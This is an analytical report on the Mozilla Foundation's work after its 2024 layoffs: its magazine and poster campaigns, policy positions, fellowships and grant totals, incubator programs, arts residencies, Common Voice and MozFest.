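The Foundation's largest new venture in public communication is *Nothing Personal*, which it calls a "counterculture magazine". It launched the magazine on 15 October 2025 for Generation Z and millennial readers (Mozilla Foundation, 2025). The executive editor, Bourree Lam, had worked at *The Atlantic*, *The Wall Street Journal* and Freakonomics. The Foundation planned a long feature each month, a satirical advice column edited with help from *The Onion*, and product reviews. The first feature was about communities that run their own digital infrastructure. Louis Barclay, a senior fellow at the Foundation, used the advice column, "Superficial Intelligences", to make fun of technological solutions that do not suit the problem.

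The magazine addresses AI mostly through culture. Lam presented it as "human-made journalism" while publishers were considering replacing writers with AI. Dayo Lamolo, then head of strategic communications, said it would tell stories about how technology had changed society and give readers room to imagine alternatives. This matches one of the tasks Surman gave Syed in May 2024, changing the narrative on AI. The Foundation pays for the journalism, so the magazine does not depend on advertising or subscriptions. This protects its reviews from commercial pressure, but its survival depends on the Foundation's budget.

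In September 2026 the Foundation took a more confrontational approach and put up posters around New York mocking technology billionaires. The News International's *Mozilla calls out Zuckerberg, Musk in new NYC ad campaign* (2026) reported that the targets included Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos. One poster, with the line "Mark gets into eyewear", made fun of Meta's camera glasses, which some wearers had used to harass strangers. Others featured Mozilla fellows as a contrast, including Rose Njeri Tunguru, who is building infrastructure that helps Kenyans check election results for themselves.

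The Foundation put the posters on walls and barricades near the United Nations during the General Assembly, and in neighborhoods where many technology workers live. It also paid social media influencers to visit the sites and make content about them. Bhorat wanted to "poke a hole in the mythology" that new technology can come about in only one way.

The advocacy division's best-known campaigns, such as the car study, began with research and then pressed named companies to change their practices. The posters make a broader argument about who deserves admiration and attention, and The News International reported no specific demand of Meta or any other company. Meta had already promised in July to delete content linked to covert filming and harassment, so the posters did not prompt that promise.

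The newer approach could still work. Posters and satire may reach people who would never read a privacy report, and attention to the fellows might help their projects. But the effects will be even harder to measure than those of the earlier campaigns, because a change in how people think about innovation leaves little evidence linking it to the Foundation's work. The request for platform data is more useful to regulators because it covers specific information under a specific law, and the companies' refusals are on record.

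### Policy work across Mozilla

In the November 2024 post, Syed also promised that Mozilla would continue its policy work "across our entities", with a focus on AI, privacy and competition. That promise was easier to keep than the one about campaigns, because Linda Griffin's global public policy team was outside the closed division.

The 2025 strategy treated policy staff much more favorably than campaigners. Mozilla listed its policy teams twice among its key assets, for their record of defending open-source AI in 2024 and for their relationships with governments in the US and the EU. It put a group called Mozilla.org, then still inside the Foundation, in charge of coordinating policy so that all of Mozilla's organizations would approach governments "in a unified way". The stated purpose was to create opportunities and avoid risks for Mozilla. This was narrower than the Foundation's earlier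 aim of holding the makers of AI to account, though the two often coincide. For example, rules that favor open-source AI would help both Mozilla's own AI business and independent researchers.

Mozilla's positions since the cuts have followed the same priorities. In the February 2025 interview with Tech Brew, Surman called for more American investment in open-source AI, with money for the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, and continued funding for the National AI Research Resource, a federal program that gives researchers computing power and data. He said Mozilla had pressed the previous administration for similar support and regarded the issue as bipartisan. In June 2025, Mozilla planned to help governments develop "sovereign AI", AI that a country can own and control, and to encourage them to share resources such as computing power.

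These positions mostly ask governments to fund or adopt alternatives to the largest companies' AI. The October 2025 request for platform data follows the older practice of demanding transparency from those companies. Both kinds of work were under way in the year after the layoffs. Mozilla's *Behind the Manifesto* (2025), the policy team's review of its year, published in December, describes the team's aim as keeping technology policy centered on openness and competition.

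Policy coordination changed again in 2026. In June, Surman announced in Mozilla's *The web is evolving. So are we* (2026) that Mozilla.org had become a separate nonprofit that would allocate funding, manage Mozilla's brands and shape long-term strategy. The announcement did not mention public policy, but according to Mozilla's wiki, the whole Mozilla.org team had left the Foundation. If policy coordination moved with that team, it is now in an organization that Surman leads, while Syed remains responsible for the Foundation's public campaigns.

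## Fellowships, grants and MozFest after the cuts

The global programs division, which Syed closed along with advocacy, had run the Foundation's fellowships, grants and festival, MozFest. The festival went ahead in 2025 and 2026, the fellowships continued after a long gap between cohorts, and new grantmaking stopped for about a year.

### Fellowships

The Foundation had two fellowship programs in 2024. One placed technologists with civil society groups in East Africa, the Middle East and North Africa, Brazil, India and Mexico. The Foundation's *Tech + Society Fellowship* page lists the program's ten fellows for 2024 to 2026, including Aziz Tworo, a Ugandan data scientist working with a coalition of human rights defenders, and Angela Chukunzira, who has studied platform workers in Nairobi. The fellows were due to start in August 2024, two months before the layoffs.

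The other program, the Senior Fellowship, paid experienced people to pursue their own projects. In March 2024, the Mozilla Foundation's *Seeking Bold Public Interest Technologists* sought up to ten people working on trustworthy AI for two-year terms starting in October, the month of the cuts. On 5 December, Lindsey Dodson wrote in the Foundation's *Build in the Open* that new fellows would arrive in January 2025. The Foundation also decided to merge the two programs.

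In August 2025 the Mozilla Foundation listed 17 people as its "2025 cohort", but ten of them were the Tech + Society fellows from 2024. The other seven, including Sayash Kapoor and Louis Barclay, most likely came from the senior call, which closed to applications in May 2024. If so, the Foundation recruited all 17 either before the layoffs or from applications it already had by then.

The 2026 fellows were the first recruited entirely under the new structure. The terms below come from the Foundation's calls, except the Tech + Society stipend, which comes from *Mozilla Tech Society Fellowship*, a listing for applicants on Scholarships.af.

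| Cohort | Fellows | Term | Money per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech + Society, 2024–2026 | 10 | 18–24 months | $60,000 a year |
| Senior call of 2024, probably the new fellows of 2025 | 7 | up to 24 months | $100,000 a year, full time |
| Embedded track, 2026 | up to 10 across both tracks | 12 months | $75,000, plus $25,000 for the project |
| Independent track, 2026 | up to 10 across both tracks | 12 months | $100,000, plus $25,000 for the project |

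An embedded fellow, who works with a host organization, earns more per year than a Tech + Society fellow did but less in total, because the term is shorter. A full-time senior fellow could have earned $200,000 over two years, twice the current stipend for independent work.

New fellows started every calendar year, provided the 2026 cohort began on time. But the Foundation took no nominations between the 2024 calls and 9 November 2025, and the next announcement after the January 2025 arrivals was planned for June 2026, about 17 months later. In late July 2026 the Mozilla Foundation's *Supporting tech's next leaders* page still listed eleven fellows, all from 2025. Rose Njeri Tunguru, whom the Foundation featured on its New York posters that September, appears on neither 2025 list. She may be a 2026 fellow or a former one.

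The fellowships' subjects have broadened since 2024, when the senior call concerned trustworthy AI and its effects on excluded communities. For 2026, the Mozilla Foundation's *2026 Mozilla Fellows Request for Nominations* lists six areas: privacy, audits of AI systems, climate justice, protection for creators, community control of data, and open internet infrastructure. Reviewers assess candidates' values, leadership, likely impact and fit with the track, and whether their projects are feasible in 12 months. Dodson had written that fellows should have the technical skill to redesign systems as well as criticize them.

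One project on offer for 2026 could combine the two. Instituto Fogo Cruzado, a Brazilian nonprofit that studies armed violence, wanted a fellow to expand its tracking of police violence from 4 state capitals to 27. The fellow would write programs to collect text from websites and use language-processing software to turn it into data. They would own the resulting work, but would have to live in Brazil and release the code under an open license. The plan is ambitious for one person in one year, and automated collection could undercount violence in cities where few incidents are reported online. If it worked, though, it would give human rights groups evidence to use against the authorities, much as the advocacy division's car study gave consumer groups evidence against manufacturers.

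Outside money now supports much of this program. In September 2025 the Ford Foundation approved $3 million for the fellowships from August 2025 to July 2028. Its *Core Support for the Mozilla Fellowships Program* lists Brazil, Egypt, Kenya, Mexico, South Africa and Zimbabwe as the countries that benefit. The grant averages $1 million a year, and stipends and project budgets for ten fellows would cost between $1 million and $1.25 million, so Ford could be covering most of a cohort's direct costs.

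Ford had supported the program before. When Mozilla named 25 fellows for 2018–2019, it said that Ford had jointly funded those placed with host organizations. Ford renewed its support after the layoffs, which suggests that they did not damage its confidence in the program. The stated purpose of the renewed support is to build a field of technologists "advocating for an equitable and open internet", so at least one large funder still expects advocacy from the fellows.

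### Grants through 2024

Before the cuts, the Foundation used the Mozilla Technology Fund to support open-source projects on problems such as the environment and bias in AI. The fund offered each project in its 2023 cohort up to $50,000 and a year of mentoring, according to Opportunities for Africans, and required recipients to join monthly calls to share their progress. The Data Futures Lab's interests included data cooperatives, whose members decide how others may use their information. The Mozilla Foundation's *What We Fund* page now lists both the fund and the lab as past programs.

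Grantable's *Mozilla Foundation funder profile* (2026) adds up the grants to organizations that the Foundation itemized in its Form 990s:

| Year | Grants | Total ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 34 | 3.14 |
| 2020 | 22 | 0.90 |
| 2021 | 32 | 2.60 |
| 2022 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 2023 | 41 | 3.78 |
| 2024 | 18 | 0.71 |

Grantable's revenue and expense figures match those that ProPublica takes from the same returns, which is some reason to trust its grant totals.

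Grantable correctly reports that the Foundation's giving fell 73 percent from 2021 to 2024, but the decline was not steady. Totals were high in 2019, 2021 and 2023 and low in the years between, perhaps because the Foundation awarded many grants in two-year cycles. Between 2020 and 2024, both low years, giving fell 21 percent. It peaked in 2023, then fell 81 percent in 2024. The layoffs can explain little of that drop because they came ten months into the year.

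The totals also understate the Foundation's giving because they exclude grants to individuals and, apparently, grants to organizations abroad (every city on Grantable's list is in the United States). For 2023, executives told the board that global programs had awarded more than $6.4 million, compared with $3.8 million in the table. Inside Philanthropy reports a figure of about $5.5 million for "a recent year".

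The itemized grants for 2024 mostly paid for research and teaching. Columbia University received $150,000 for work on openness and accountability in AI. Aspiration, a nonprofit that helps other charities use technology, received $110,000 for the AI Now Institute's policy tracker and its research on AI business models. Five universities and colleges received $49,000 each to continue the Responsible Computing Challenge.

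### From a pause to an incubator

By early December 2024, the Mozilla Foundation had announced that "2025 will be a year of experimentation" for its grants. It argued that good projects often fail after the prototype stage because they cannot find lasting support, and it wanted to reduce these gaps by funding projects for longer and coordinating with other funders. It asked what a Foundation-run accelerator might look like, how to find projects that grow out of a community's own needs, and how to use MozFest and Mozilla's companies to find them.

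The Mozilla Foundation said on its *What We Fund* page in 2025 that new grant programs were "on hold" while it worked on a strategy. Work it had already funded continued to appear, including a November 2024 study of bias in AI for maternal health care by Min'enhle Ncube of the University of Cape Town.

The Foundation appears to have awarded little during this period, judging by its running totals. It counted more than $33 million in awards since 2015 on the page from 2025, and $35 million in August 2026. The difference implies about $2 million in awards in more than a year, compared with $6.4 million in 2023 alone. However, both totals are rounded, and the Foundation has not counted consistently. In its call for Tech + Society fellows, it had claimed $75 million of trustworthy AI grantmaking in five years.

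The experiment took shape on 6 November 2025, when the Foundation launched an incubator, a program that combines grants with coaching and introductions to other funders. Mozilla Foundation's *Good tech needs more runway* (2025) names the first four recipients:

- MethaneMapper, in the United States, uses satellite data and AI to track harmful gases.
- Code Carbon, in France, helps developers measure and reduce the carbon footprint of their software.
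- EDIA, from Fundación Vía Libre in Argentina, lets communities test large language models for bias.
- Air Quality for Asunción, in Paraguay, produces pollution forecasts for local residents.

The next round, Democracy x AI, had a budget of $1 million. Ten projects would receive $50,000 each, and two of them would later receive another $250,000 each. The initial award is no larger than the Mozilla Technology Fund's maximum, so the main change is the follow-up money. The Foundation will spend 60 percent of the budget on those two projects, in the hope that they will last.

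Applications opened on 12 February 2026. According to Opportunities for Youth (2026), reviewers considered how clearly a team understood the problem and the community affected, as well as its likely impact, openness and chances of supporting itself. They also wanted a range of countries and methods. The Mozilla Foundation's *Democracy x AI Cohort* page reports 1,073 applications from 114 countries for the ten places, a success rate below 1 percent. The largest share, 44 percent, concerned trust in institutions and accountability. Tools for fact-checking, tracking legislation and auditing AI systems were among the most competitive categories.

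The Foundation bases the program on the hypothesis that AI "could strengthen democracy rather than erode it" if people build it differently. The ten teams began the 12-month program in mid-2026, so they have had little time to test this hypothesis. The number of applications shows strong demand for such funding, particularly after a year without open calls, but it isn't evidence that the tools work.

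### Artists and Counterstructures

Counterstructures is a ten-week residency for artists who work with technology. For the 2026 New York edition, the Foundation worked with Rhizome, a digital art organization. Rhizome's *CALL* (2025) offered each resident $2,500, including $500 for materials. Residents had to live in New York, know some programming and attend weekly sessions from February to April. A four-person jury of artists and designers chose the residents, who each had to produce a prototype and a 750-word report.

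Eight residents, one of them a duo, showed their work at the New Museum on 16 May. The work included tools for sharing knowledge without a hierarchy, sensors that make environmental damage visible, and interfaces that reveal the hidden labor behind AI (Mozilla Foundation, 2026). The residents' payments totaled about $20,000, less than the project budget of a single 2026 fellow. The residency is therefore a much smaller expense for the Foundation than its place in the new structure might suggest.

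A larger arts program took the same approach with help from other funders. In January 2026, the Doris Duke Foundation's *Announcing a Multi-foundation $6.5M Commitment* (2026) introduced Artists Make Technology, a joint program with the Mozilla Foundation for performing artists. The Hewlett and Ford foundations are also partners, so the $6.5 million does not show how much Mozilla itself spent. The program took grant proposals in February, and the Mozilla and Doris Duke foundations brought artists together in Detroit in November.

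### Common Voice and Mozilla Data Collective

The Foundation's 2025 strategy favored building shared data over criticizing companies, and Common Voice is the most established example of this approach. Volunteers donate recordings of their speech, and developers can use them to build voice technology for languages that commercial products serve poorly. The Foundation calls Common Voice the largest "people-powered" voice data set in the world and reports more than a million donated voices.

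Mozilla Data Collective extends the idea from one collection to a platform where groups can share their own data sets. In a December 2025 post reproduced by Lightnews (2025), Mozilla traced the platform to Common Voice and the Data Futures Lab and said it "gives communities control over how their data fuels AI". The Data Futures Lab's grants have ended, but the platform apparently still uses some of the lab's ideas.

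Control matters because openness alone can work against the people who supply the data. If anyone may reuse a collection of recordings, a large company can do so without giving anything back to the speakers. A community with control over the recordings could refuse such a company, set conditions or ask for payment. Mozilla's promise is hard to judge without knowing how often communities have used these powers. It is also unclear who decides for a "community" when the speakers of a language disagree.

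### MozFest

MozFest moved to Barcelona in 2025 and ran from 7 to 9 November, a year after the Foundation closed the division that had organized it. The four incubator teams, funded by the Foundation's new grants, were due to present their work on the main stage.

The festival returned to Barcelona from 28 to 30 October 2026 with the theme "Wilding", an invitation to loosen rigid systems so that communities and technologies can develop together. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, sent four staff members to speak and meet other participants. *EFF's Reflections from MozFest 2026* (Collings, York and colleagues, 2026) describes a large gathering of panels, talks and practical workshops, and a digital rights movement trying to respond to AI while imagining a fairer digital future.

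Other groups used the festival for work that resembles the Foundation's former research on technology companies. The Pulitzer Center, a journalism nonprofit, announced in *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* that nine reporters investigating AI would meet its previous fellows at MozFest to exchange methods. The nine reporters' subjects include surveillance technology and the models that governments use to make decisions.
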